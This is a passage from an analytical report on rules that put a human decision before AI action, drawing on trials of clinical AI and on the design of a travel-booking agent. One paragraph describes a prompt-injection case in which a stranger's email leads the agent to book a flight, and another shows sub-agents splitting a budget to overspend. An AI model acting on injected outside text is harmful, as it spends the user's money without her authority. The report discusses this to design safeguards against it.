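| Insulin taken as instructed | 83% | 50% |
| Mild episodes of low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |
| Severe episodes | 0 | 0 |

This software had more freedom than Utah's renewal AI because it could change a dose. But it made every change under a rule that the clinician had approved, and Nayak and colleagues stress that they did not design it to choose doses independently. The clinicians stayed involved, and four adjusted a patient's rules during the trial. The result is good evidence that software can carry out a precise human decision, but much weaker evidence about software that uses its own judgement. A nurse who phoned patients every day with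 the same rules might have done as well.

The safety figures are less informative. They come partly from the patients' own logs, so some low blood sugar may have gone uncounted in usual-care patients who neglected their logs. With no severe episodes among 16 patients, the true rate over eight weeks could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

UpDoc, a commercial app for managing insulin that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in December 2025, divides the work in the same way. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) reports that, according to the company, large language models talk to the patients and major health systems are starting to use the app. The models do not set the dose. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the software calculates each dose from the clinician's plan,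 and future updates must keep that calculation deterministic, so that the same readings always produce the same dose. The company won clearance by showing that UpDoc was equivalent to an older insulin product. The summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable", so the clearance adds no evidence about patients' health.

More adaptable software has not always helped. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a randomised trial by Unsworth and colleagues in people with type 1 diabetes. Each participant spent 12 weeks with a calculator that used data from past meals to personalise insulin doses, and 12 weeks with one that did not adapt. Among the 33 people analysed, the adaptive calculator was safe but did not control blood sugar better than the simpler one. Users accepted 79% of the adaptive calculator's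 suggested doses and 94% of the simpler one's.

### Telephone calls after cataract surgery

Dora, an automated caller that some British hospitals use, typically telephones patients three or four weeks after uncomplicated cataract surgery and asks about redness, pain, vision problems, flashing lights and floaters. According to *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*, a fixed rule then gives each patient a "pass" or "fail", which a clinician reviews. The surgeon has already made the important decision, and Dora never starts or changes a treatment.

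*Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* cites a study at several hospitals by Meinert and colleagues, in which Dora identified 94% of the patients who needed further care and correctly cleared 86% of those who did not. If 100 of every 1,000 patients needed further care, Dora would miss six of them and unnecessarily flag 126 of the others. Missing six may be acceptable if a clinician reviews the calls and patients know whom to contact when their sight gets worse. Without those protections, a patient with a missed infection could lose an eye.

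*Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* reports that a Dutch version that called one week after surgery cleared only 36 patients, or 41%. Even in routine follow-up, most patients still needed a call from a clinician, possibly because eyes are often sore so soon after an operation. In a forthcoming trial, a language model will conduct the conversation in several languages, but the fixed rule and the clinician's review will stay.

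### A heart-failure agent that may change prescriptions

The most ambitious follow-up project has no results yet. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds high-risk health research, launched ADVOCATE in January 2026 to develop an autonomous AI agent for heart disease. According to Apadula, in *ARPA-H’s ADVOCATE Program*, an amendment narrowed it to heart failure. People with heart failure often take several drugs whose doses need regular adjustment, and nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist.

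ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) describes a clinician "prescribing" the agent to a patient. The agent may then change existing prescriptions without waiting for approval, and the document also lists new prescriptions among the agent's possible actions. The clinician goes first by deciding to use the agent, but the AI may then choose the drug. A patient already in follow-up care for heart failure can therefore still receive a new prescription from the AI.

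ARPA-H has chosen Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc to build competing agents. UpDoc plans to check every action its agent proposes against rules clinicians have written. A Stanford team is building a second AI to supervise the agents, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate them independently.

| Phase | Length | Test | Limit on serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
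| 1A | 12 months | Comparison with cardiologists on synthetic patients | Below 5% |
| 1B | 12 months | Comparison with cardiologists on simulated patients | Below 3% |
| 2 | 15 months | Randomised comparison with usual care in health systems | None in advance; researchers count hospital stays, deaths and other harm |

The error limits are entry requirements for the next phase and would be far too high for ordinary care. If the 3% applied to each decision, an agent that made 50 decisions a year for one patient would make an average of 1.5 serious errors a year. ARPA-H also requires the companies to apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of their contracts. UpDoc's award, worth up to $9.2 million, became public in September 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*). If its 39 months began around then, the randomised studies would finish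 around the end of 2029.

### AMIE: the AI opens the case and a doctor decides

The best-studied AI for first contact is Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. In its trials, the AI interviews the patient first and a human makes the decision afterwards, the reverse of the order a stage-based rule requires. The trials can show how well an AI gathers information about a new problem, but not what would happen if it treated that problem alone.

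In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version of AMIE that is not allowed to give patients individual medical advice. It takes the history, then drafts a note with a likely diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. An experienced doctor edits the draft and either approves the message or arranges to speak to the patient. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job under the same restrictions.

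AMIE asked about 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important, compared with 40% and 52% for the two human groups. Its leading diagnosis was correct in 82% of scenarios, compared with 53% for the doctors and 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. But doctors don't usually work by typing to patients while withholding all advice, and Vedadi and colleagues accept that the study probably underestimates the clinicians.

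The supervising doctors did not reliably improve AMIE's work. Their edits made its diagnoses better in about 7% of scenarios and worse in 22%. Independent experts approved of the supervising doctor's final decision in only half of AMIE's cases, although that was a higher share than for either human group. AMIE had also missed more than a third of the warning symptoms, and a doctor who reads only the transcript can't get information that AMIE didn't ask for.

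AMIE has since talked to real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults described their problem to AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. AMIE named possible diagnoses for them to discuss, and the clinic sent the conversation to whoever was due to see them. A physician watched each chat live and could stop it. No chat had to be stopped, but the supervising physicians stepped in with a comment three times, once to rule out an emergency.

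Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and put it first in 56%. Reviewers who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and better value. Patients and clinicians never saw AMIE's treatment plans, so those plans could not have caused harm.

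The 90% figure may overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which often rested on the judgement of a clinician who could have read AMIE's list before seeing the patient. If the list influenced that judgement, AMIE was scored against a diagnosis it had helped to shape. The study also had no comparison group of patients who skipped the chat, so it cannot show whether AMIE made care better or worse.

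All of these patients were already registered with the clinic, so they were not completely new. Before AMIE began, the clinic's staff had decided that none needed emergency care, and recognising an emergency is probably the most dangerous part of first contact. The study also excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint was about mental health.

Some companies already use a similar division of work. Vedadi and colleagues describe K Health, whose chatbot interviews patients and lists possible diagnoses and treatments before a clinician takes over. A physician reviews every prescription before it is issued.

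Newer systems are improving in simulation. Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *ResidencyRL*, trained a Google model on thousands of simulated consultations, including some with patients who hide information or resist advice. Training raised its diagnostic accuracy in difficult consultations from 81% to 88% and cut its rate of missed warning signs by 31%. In a blinded comparison, clinicians preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 88% of 97 cases. The researchers say the model still needs testing with real patients.

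One of their simulated patients shows how hard it can be to separate first contact from follow-up care. Wendi, aged 33, has swollen lips that are getting worse, and suspects an allergy. She mentions that she takes "a blood pressure pill", but will not name it unless the AI asks directly. Lisinopril and related drugs can cause this kind of swelling, which can block the airway and sometimes starts months or years after the first tablet. Wendi could be at first contact for the swelling and in follow-up for her blood pressure at the same time. If an AI that renews prescriptions treated her as a routine returning patient, it might give her more of the drug that was making her ill.

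### Why these trials don't settle the question

| System | Evidence | Who decides on treatment | What the AI may do without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin speaker | 32 patients, half with the AI | A clinician, beforehand | Change the dose by the clinician's rules |
| Dora | Patients after uncomplicated surgery | A surgeon, beforehand | Question patients and sort them for review |
| ADVOCATE | No patient results yet | A clinician chooses the agent | Change prescriptions, if the FDA authorises it |
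| Supervised AMIE | Actors in 60 scenarios | A doctor, afterwards | Take a history |
| AMIE in the Boston clinic | 100 patients | A clinician, afterwards | Take a history and suggest diagnoses, with a physician watching |

The follow-up systems with results look safe so far, but they differ from AMIE in much more than the stage at which they're used. The insulin speaker and Dora follow fixed rules, whereas AMIE is a language model that chooses its own questions. If the insulin software is safer than AMIE, its narrow instructions may be the reason. A language model with few restrictions in follow-up could be more dangerous than a fixed questionnaire at first contact.

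A fair comparison would use one system at both stages. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) partly does this. Actors played out 100 scenarios, each with a first visit and two follow-up visits, once with the AI system AMIE and once with a primary care doctor. Specialists then rated every visit without knowing whether AMIE or a doctor had conducted it.

At the first visit, the specialists judged 88% of AMIE's plans appropriate overall, compared with 74% of the doctors'. The gap narrowed at later visits and was no longer statistically significant. AMIE's treatments followed clinical guidelines in 89% of first visits, 91% of second visits and 93% of third visits, while the doctors' figures rose from 75% to 81%. By these measures, AMIE was only slightly weaker at first contact than in follow-up.

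That result is weak evidence against the view that AI most needs a human at the first visit. But specialists rated the quality of the plans, and the patients were actors, so the study didn't measure actual harm. AMIE also continued its own treatment at the later visits, whereas under a stage-based rule it would take over a treatment that a human had chosen, perhaps without the notes explaining that choice.

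### The missing trial

None of these studies compares harm to real patients from the same AI at first contact and in follow-up. Comparing only the number of mistakes among new and returning patients could mislead, because new patients may be sicker, which could make an AI look worse at first contact even if it handled both stages equally well.

A better trial would recruit people with newly discovered high blood pressure and randomise them twice: once to decide who conducts the first visit, and once to decide who handles the next year of care. That produces four groups:

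| First visit | Follow-up | What the group represents |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Clinician | Ordinary care |
| Clinician | AI | A stage-based rule |
| AI | Clinician | The reverse of a stage-based rule |
| AI | AI | Care without a human |

The AI would be the same version throughout, have the same access to records and test results, and act without prior approval. The main outcome would be serious harm within a year, defined as a death, an emergency hospital admission or a lasting injury that reviewers trace to the treatment or to a missed diagnosis. The reviewers would not know which group the patient was in.

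Comparing the two middle groups is the most direct way to answer the question. Each patient in them sees a clinician at one stage and the AI at the other, so if more patients are harmed when the AI goes first, AI is more dangerous at first contact than in follow-up. The other two groups show how much harm occurs without AI, and whether a clinician at either stage catches the AI's mistakes.

Rare harm makes such a trial large. If the true rates of harm in the two middle groups are *p* and *q*, the number of patients needed in each group is about:

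n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Harm when the clinician goes first | Harm when the AI goes first | Patients per group | Patients in all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 9,300 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 4,700 | 18,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | 94,000 |

The middle row matches the difference in hospital admissions that Morita and colleagues found in Japan between in-person and remote first consultations. Even the smallest of these trials would need more than 90 times as many patients as the Boston study of AMIE, before allowing for dropouts.

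An ethics committee would probably not let an AI treat thousands of new patients alone without earlier evidence. An easier first step is to run the AI in shadow mode, recording what it would have done while clinicians provide the care. Independent doctors could then count its serious errors in new and returning patients. Errors are more common than injuries, so a few thousand cases might reveal a large difference between the stages. But shadow mode cannot show how patients would respond to the AI's advice, or how often a pharmacist or relative would notice a mistake in time.

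Kaiser Permanente, one of the health systems in ADVOCATE, plans shadow-mode tests and randomised trials of the heart-failure agents. The trials will compare the agent with usual care in patients who already have a diagnosis, which covers the first two groups. Covering the other two would require letting the same agent diagnose heart failure and start treatment.

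## Do people judge better when they go first or must ask for the AI?

A stage-based rule depends on the quality of the human's first decision, because the AI then acts on it. Experiments have tested two ways of protecting that quality. In some, people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In others, the AI gives its answer only when someone asks for it, as under human-initiated escalation. In nearly all of these studies, the person judges a single case, such as a diagnosis, and makes the final decision.

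### The pull of the first answer

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, even when they have good reason to change it, which psychologists call anchoring. A doctor who reads an AI's diagnosis before studying the patient's notes may give too much weight to whatever fits that diagnosis. But a doctor who has already written down a diagnosis can become anchored to it and may dismiss good advice from the AI. Having the human go first therefore improves decisions only if it leads people to reject more bad advice than good.

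Bad advice can do a lot of damage when people see it straight away. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, though the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

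| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with 27 readers. But a real product might be wrong much less often than three times in ten, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. They also all saw the suggestions before rating the images, so the experiment shows how far people follow bad advice but doesn't test whether going first would have protected them.

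Experience gave more protection in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marks aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in an artery. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% for the same scans without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings either way. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, so chance may partly explain why the very experienced readers appeared unaffected.

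A stage-based rule avoids this kind of error only if the first decision is free of AI advice. Utah's renewal AI checks pharmacy records, which cannot show whether a chatbot suggested the lisinopril.

### Answering before the AI does

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders directly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each looked for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image. The other eight had to record their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

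The AI gave each finding a percentage and added a red flag if it was 60% or more. Findings just below and just above that line differ little, so a jump in how often radiologists reported them would suggest that they were following the flag. Radiologists who saw the AI at once reported 20% of the findings just below the line and 48% of those just above it. Among those who answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%. Some of this smaller jump must reflect real differences between the images, since that group made nearly all its decisions before seeing a flag. In a fuller statistical analysis, the jump was 24 percentage points for those who saw the AI at once and 11 for those who answered first, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

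The radiologists who saw the AI first were more easily influenced by it, but they were no less accurate. They got 91% of findings right, compared with 90% for those who answered first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seeing the AI first raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the findings experts agree on most easily, the AI-first group scored 96% when the AI was right, compared with 94% for the other group, and 62% compared with 66% when it was wrong.

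High accuracy was also easy to achieve, because only about 7% of the possible findings were present. A radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%. The AI-first group missed 16% of the findings that were present, and the other group missed 17%. This comparison is more informative, but it doesn't show a clear difference between the two orders either.

More surprisingly, the eight radiologists who went first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they deferred to it about 5% of the time.

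The radiologists who went first should probably have deferred to the AI more often. Their final answers disagreed with the AI's on 11% of findings, and their accuracy was four percentage points below the AI's 94%. Each finding is either present or absent, so one side had to be right in every disagreement. The AI must therefore have been right and the radiologist wrong on about 7.5% of all findings, and the reverse on about 3.5%, which means the AI was right in roughly two disagreements out of three. "Right" here means agreeing with at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled each image earlier, and the researchers deliberately picked images that divided those experts. Even so, going first seems to have made these radiologists less likely to follow the AI's advice when it was right as well as when it was wrong.

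Doctors in a later trial were much more willing to reconsider. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors up to six difficult written cases, taken from real patients. Graders scored each answer on its possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The researchers randomly assigned 27 doctors to see a customised GPT-4's analysis from the start. The other 43 wrote their answers first, then pasted them into the AI, which gave its own analysis and compared the two.

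| | AI's answer first | Person's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Veterinary radiologists: accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Veterinary radiologists: AI-flagged findings they reported | 71% | 65% |
| Veterinary radiologists: median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Doctors: average score | 85% | 82% |
| Doctors: average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The three-point difference between the doctors' scores could be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a lead of about eight points for the AI-first group to a lead of about two for the other group. The AI-first group scored nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. That gap is less likely to be due to chance, but it was one of several secondary comparisons, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that one will show a large gap by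 chance.

The doctors who went first had scored 75% before they consulted the AI, and its advice raised their average by about seven points. Their marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI alone scored 87% on a sample of 30 answers, which was not significantly different from either group's score, so Everett and colleagues found no sign that doctors with the AI did better than the AI by itself.

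Several differences may explain why these doctors listened to the AI when the radiologists hardly did. The radiologists saw a percentage and a flag, while the doctors got a written critique of their own reasoning and had to decide whether to keep or change each answer. The doctors had also volunteered for a study of AI, and most of them already used such tools. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which of these mattered most, but a critique of a person's own answer is probably harder to ignore than a flag.

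When the doctor went first, the AI became anchored too, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. In 29 matching cases where the AI had not seen a doctor's answer, its list contained all three of those doctors' diagnoses only 3% of the time. Doctors who wanted a second opinion therefore often got one close to their own. A designer could prevent this by giving the AI only the patient's details at first, and passing on the doctor's answer once the AI has committed to its own.

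Both experiments used models that are now old. As models improve and are right in a larger share of their disagreements with people, ignoring them leads to more mistakes, and so do workflows that encourage people to ignore them. Better models also give bad advice less often, but people may find that advice harder to spot. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that fluent, confident language could make people trust generative AI more than it deserves, though the review found no study that had tested this directly.

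### People have to know that they need help

A designer can hide the AI's advice until the user asks for it, instead of controlling who goes first. This is one kind of "cognitive forcing", which means designs that push people to think for themselves before they accept a machine's answer. Another kind makes the user wait while the AI appears to work. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on an AI significantly more than showing people the reasons for its recommendations.

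That finding covers cognitive forcing methods as a group, so it doesn't show the effect of advice on request alone. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, so the method may do least for those most inclined to accept an answer without checking it. People also tended to trust and like a design less when they performed better with it. The veterinary radiologists may have reacted similarly, since those who had to answer first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group.

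Overreliance is only one way to go wrong, however. If the AI speaks only when asked, a person has to notice that something is amiss, and somebody who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. A simple formula separates the steps:

share of errors corrected = *a* × *c* × *h*

Here *a* is the chance that a person asks the AI for help in a case they would otherwise get wrong, *c* is the chance that the AI then spots the error, and *h* is the chance that the person acts on the warning. Suppose the AI spots 80% of errors and people act on half of its warnings. If they asked for help in every case they would otherwise get wrong, they would correct 40% of their errors. If they asked in only one in five of those cases, they would correct 8%.

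How often people use a tool is weak evidence about *a*. A clinician might consult an AI in half of all visits and still miss most errors if the errors occur in the visits that seemed easy.

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, ran into this problem. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who is not a doctor but has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. In February 2024 the network added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. An officer who wanted advice clicked a button, chose a kind of feedback, and received comments from a large language model on the notes so far.

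Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, examined the records of 258,106 visits over the next eight months and interviewed staff. Officers used the tool in 21.7% of visits overall, and its use rose from 4% to 47% over the period. They gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the responses they rated, but they often didn't consult the tool when a case looked familiar. Some reserved it for complex or ambiguous patients, and others occasionally used it to confirm decisions they had already made.

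Obong'o and colleagues concluded that overconfidence will limit the usefulness of a tool that waits for requests, because clinicians won't ask in some cases where advice would have helped. This is plausible, but they did not check whether the visits without AI advice contained more mistakes. Some officers also complained of slow internet connections, which would discourage requests too.

### From a button to an automatic warning

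In January 2025 Penda rebuilt AI Consult so that officers no longer had to ask for it. Whenever an officer finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the AI checks the notes in the background. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer may open or ignore. A red warning pops up, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing but can still leave the decision unchanged.

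This design drops only the requirement to ask for the AI's input. The officer still goes first at each step, writing down a diagnosis before the AI comments on it, and makes every decision.

The designers found that timing matters even within a single visit. They first considered running the check when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. The new version gives feedback earlier, while the officer can still change the plan without embarrassment.

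*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of the new version in 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given about half the officers in each clinic access to it. Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the AI. The main comparison covers seven weeks in March and April 2025.

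| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22–41% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 1–19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7–24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7–18% | 14 |

Each of these reductions is unlikely to be due to chance, but the raters saw only what officers had written. A tool that prompts people to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was, which may help explain why history-taking improved the most. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study, chose the raters and helped write the paper.

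Automatic warnings were not enough by themselves at first. In the first month, diagnostic errors fell by 6% and treatment errors by 4%, and both drops could have been due to chance. Officers with the tool left serious (red) warnings unresolved almost as often as the tool would have found in the notes of officers without it. Penda then fixed technical delays, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and told officers how they ranked in dealing with red warnings. Among officers with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, compared with about 40% among those without it. Officers with the tool also began to trigger fewer red warnings, which suggests that they were learning from them.

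Patients did not clearly benefit from the AI. About a week after their visit, 3.8% of those whose officer had the AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose officer did not have it, a difference that could be due to chance.

A later trial in the same network focused on patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription.

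Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no clear difference. It had enough patients to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, but could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so even better decisions may barely change the failure rate within two weeks.

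The trial again found better written diagnoses and treatment plans. Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red warnings and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's choice to follow or not follow the advice was clinically unjustified in 72% of cases. In the formula, automatic warnings raise *a* almost to 1 but leave *h* low. Unlike Penda's earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives for officers to act on the warnings.

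Individual patients may still have benefited greatly. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* quotes a clinical officer named Njeri, who said that on any other day she would have sent one child home. She credits the AI with helping her spot the problem. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. Advice on request would probably leave this kind of error uncaught, though one case doesn't show how often it occurs.

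This doesn't prove that automatic advice works better than advice on request, because both studies of the new version compared it with no AI. A direct test would give some officers the button and others the warnings, then count the errors in every visit, including visits where nobody asked for advice.

### From one judgement to a long case

The case for having people answer first is stronger than the case for making them ask for the AI, because answering first preserves an independent answer and did not measurably reduce accuracy in these experiments. However, people cling to the answer they have given. If the AI also waits to be asked, the errors that most need correcting may be missed because nobody thinks to question them. Penda's later design addresses both problems by letting officers answer first and then having the AI challenge their answers without being asked, but the officers still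 left much good advice unused.

A stage-based rule adopts only the first half of that design. After the doctor chooses lisinopril, the AI continues the treatment instead of questioning the choice. If the doctor has misread the case, the patient may take the wrong drug until the next checkpoint. In the experiments, people who made a mistake saw the AI's disagreement within minutes, but a prescriber in Utah may never learn of any disagreement. A regulator could reduce this risk by having the AI assess the original decision before the first renewal and send any serious disagreement to the prescriber.

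That check would work only to the extent that the AI judges independently. The GPT-4 system shifted towards the doctors' diagnoses even though it was instructed not to. An AI that continues a treatment has to see the human's decision, because it needs to know what to continue. It may therefore be worst at catching a wrong initial decision, the error that matters most in a long case. This is an inference from 58 written cases and one older model, and nobody has tested it on renewals.

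The patients in these studies also differ from those a stage-based rule covers. Korom and colleagues left out people enrolled in Penda's programme for long-term high blood pressure, and Agweyu and colleagues excluded planned wellness visits, so most patients in both studies came in with a new complaint. The results are more useful for judging how AI can support a first decision than how it should manage what follows.

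Older research on automation offers some evidence about people who hand work over and later have to take it back. Eighteen experiments, on tasks such as air traffic control and controlling uncrewed aircraft, compared lower and higher degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the machine did more of the work within one of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish, or took on a later function. With more automation, performance tended to be better in normal conditions (an average correlation of 0.51) but worse when the automation broke down and people had to resume the task (−0.34). Neither result is likely to be chance, but only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown.

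The fall was steepest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. The correlation at that step was about −0.9, though that figure seems to come from only two experiments. In follow-up under a stage-based rule, the AI also chooses the action, because it decides whether to renew and then carries out that decision.

The comparison has limits, since most participants were students, and they had to take over a task already running. A doctor who sees a patient after nine months of AI renewals has an appointment in which to take measurements, ask questions and reconsider the treatment. But the patient's record will show nine months of apparently successful treatment, which can also anchor the doctor's judgment.

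## How would a human-first rule work for a software agent?

A request to a software agent usually leaves much more undecided than a prescription does. Suppose Nora, an engineer in Dublin, asks an agent to book her trip to a meeting in Lisbon on 12 May for up to €900. She hasn't chosen a flight, a hotel or the number of nights, or said whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket.

### Booking the trip

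A stage-based rule for a software agent has to specify all five parts. Nora has to start the case herself, from an account only she can log in to, unless her employer lets an assistant or a manager start one for her. The rule should name those people, because a typed sentence doesn't show whether the person who wrote it had the authority to start a case.

A user's request for a trip should, by itself, authorise the agent only to search. Before the agent spends money, the user should approve either a specific itinerary or precise limits, such as the dates, total price, latest arrival time and cancellation terms.

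The agent then inherits the destination, the dates, the purpose and the price limit, but not permission for everything that might help with the trip. Joining a loyalty programme or sending Nora's passport number to a comparison site would cost nothing, so the price limit wouldn't prevent either. Her approval also doesn't make a purchase easier to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. The agent should therefore ask Nora specifically about non-refundable tickets.

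The user's permission could end once the agent has bought one return flight and one hotel stay, or after two days if it hasn't, since fares and plans change. If the bookings cost €640, permission to spend the remaining €260 of a €900 budget should end too. Otherwise the agent could buy a seat upgrade without a new decision from her.

The agent hands the task back to Nora if nothing suitable costs less than €900, if every flight arrives too late, or if a hotel asks something her instructions don't answer. She can also stop the agent at any time. Because the agent may not notice that it has reached a limit, some limits should be outside its control. For example, a payment card that declines any charge that would bring the total above €900 enforces the budget even if the agent has misread it.

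### When it is unclear who went first

Suppose that in January Nora tells the agent to book a Lisbon trip every quarter, and in October it buys a flight. Nora did go first, but that was nine months ago, and she may have changed jobs since. A rule that requires "an instruction from the user" would allow the purchase unless it also required the instruction to be "given or confirmed in the past 90 days." The agent could instead notify her before each purchase and leave her time to cancel, but this protects her less because she may not read the message.

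The booking agent might also pass the hotel search to a second agent. Nora has gone first for the trip, but she may not know that the second agent exists. The rule should require every action to trace back to a named person's decision, and should forbid an agent from passing on more permission than it has. The budget limit also has to cover the whole trip, however many agents work on it. Otherwise, if the booking agent gives a flight agent and a hotel agent €900 each, they can spend €1,800 between them while both stay within their limits.

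Suppose a stranger emails Nora, invites her to a conference in Porto and asks for her flight details. If the agent responds by booking a flight, the human who went first was the stranger, not Nora. Attacks that disguise outside text as the user's instruction are called prompt injection. A rule that requires only "a human" to go first would allow this booking, while one that requires "an instruction from the account holder, given directly to the agent" would forbid it.

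Messages from other people can still matter under the stricter wording. Nora might tell the agent to change her flight if the Lisbon organisers move the meeting. The agent would then learn of the move from their email, but its permission to change the flight would come from Nora. It would need to confirm that the email was genuine, and the new flight would have to fit her limits.

A proactive assistant might read Nora's calendar and offer to book her a 7 a.m. flight for €310 before she asks for anything. A rule of human first contact forbids this because the AI opened the case. A rule that requires a human originating decision allows it, as long as the agent buys nothing until she agrees. Even at the lowest level of autonomy that Feng and colleagues describe, an agent may suggest an action and carry it out after the user approves. But the offer could anchor Nora to the early flight, much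 as suggested ratings influenced the radiologists. The assistant could reduce this risk by first asking whether and when she wants to travel. The rule should also never treat silence as approval.

The hardest case is a task whose purpose changes midway. Suppose the agent has already bought the flight when the organisers move the meeting online. A hotel room in Lisbon would still fit the dates and the budget, but Nora started the task so that she could attend in person, and she no longer has a reason to go. Permission to book "within the approved dates and budget" would let the agent continue. Limiting that permission to "while the meeting is due to take place in Lisbon" would stop the agent, but only if it checks the calendar before each purchase and somebody has updated it.

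### Recurring payments in the European Union

Payment law already deals with some of these problems, because one approval from a customer often covers later charges. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) contains the EU's current rules, which are built around strong customer authentication. Customers must prove who they are with at least two of something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint).

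Under Article 14, a payer must authenticate when setting up or changing a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, and when making the first payment. The bank or other payment provider may then skip authentication for the rest of the series, but must keep monitoring for fraud. The European Commission justified the exemption by arguing that repeating a payment the customer has already confirmed carries little risk.

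Other exemptions work in a similar way:

| What the customer does | When authentication is required | What may follow without it | When it is required again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes recurring payments | When setting up the series and making the first payment | Payments of the same amount to the same payee | When the customer changes the series |
| Pays trusted payees | When creating the list of payees | Payments to anyone on the list | When the customer changes the list |
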